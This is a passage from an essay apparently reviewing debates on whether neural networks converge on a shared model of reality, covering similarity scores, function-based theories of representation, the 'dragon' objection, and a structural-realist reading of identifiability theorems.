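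Similarity scores compare such records, so they can't settle the question either. If a vision model and a language model both place the badly lit horse among the dogs, they may agree perfectly and still be wrong. Even in the three-scene world, we can't tell the two cars apart from distances alone, only by knowing which input each vector came from.

One response in philosophy is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If functions come only from evolution, the states of a neural network represent nothing. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and design. A network's states could then represent something if they reliably contribute to its success at a task. To show this, researchers would have to identify the relevant states, trace which later parts of the network use them, and explain the network's failures as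 well as its successes.

This objection is a convincing reason not to infer what models represent from their similarity scores. Models may still converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, a weaker claim that Landau and Keren accept as a possible reading of the hypothesis. They also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical sign of the disjunction problem, but those results concern how much similarity arises by chance, and even a score far above chance would not solve the problem.

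Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but deny that it reflects the fundamental level of reality. Dragons don't exist, for example, but the English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in a language model, the Portuguese word has similar neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. They explain this by saying that the patterns in words and images come from human experience, in which some things regularly occur together.

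The dragon example refutes the claim that all shared structure describes things that exist outside human culture. It is weaker evidence against the claim about statistics, because people writing about dragons and painting them are also events in the world. A model can represent those events accurately without being right about which animals exist.

### Knowing only the relations

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), proposes a reading of identifiability that avoids the question of which hidden variables are the true ones. It draws on structural realism, which holds that science discovers how things are related, not their nature. Henri Poincaré defended a version of it by observing that scientists often keep equations after abandoning the entities behind them. Cartesian and polar coordinates are a similar case,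 since they describe the same points with different numbers and neither set of numbers is the true one.

An identifiability theorem fits this view because it never recovers a unique representation. It recovers a family of representations, and only what all members of the family have in common counts as knowledge. How much that is depends on the theorem:

| Example | Recovers the variables up to | What this preserves |
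|---|---|---|
| Daunhawer and colleagues | An invertible map | Which items differ in content |
| Reizinger and colleagues | An invertible linear map | Also which items lie on a common line or plane |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | A rotation and a uniform rescaling | Also the ratios between distances |

On this reading, the true variables in a theorem only specify which relations a learner can recover. The claim that models share a model of reality is then more modest and easier to defend, because it requires only that the models have found some of the world's relations, not the world's own variables.

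The editor's albums also contain relations, so a structural realist needs a way to tell those from relations in the world. Joshi and colleagues require the structure to stay stable across environments, and they stress that what an observer can learn depends on the available interactions. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, if the mood of a text always changes together with its topic, a model can't separate the two, however much of that text it sees.

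Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparisons that would provide this variety. Researchers could train models on images and text from a simulated world whose variables they control, or on data from cultures with little in common. They could also compare models with recordings from the brains of other species. In the street example, footage from a camera left running would be enough. An encoder trained on it would place the three scenes equally far apart, and the difference from the two encoders trained on the website would reveal the editor's sorting.
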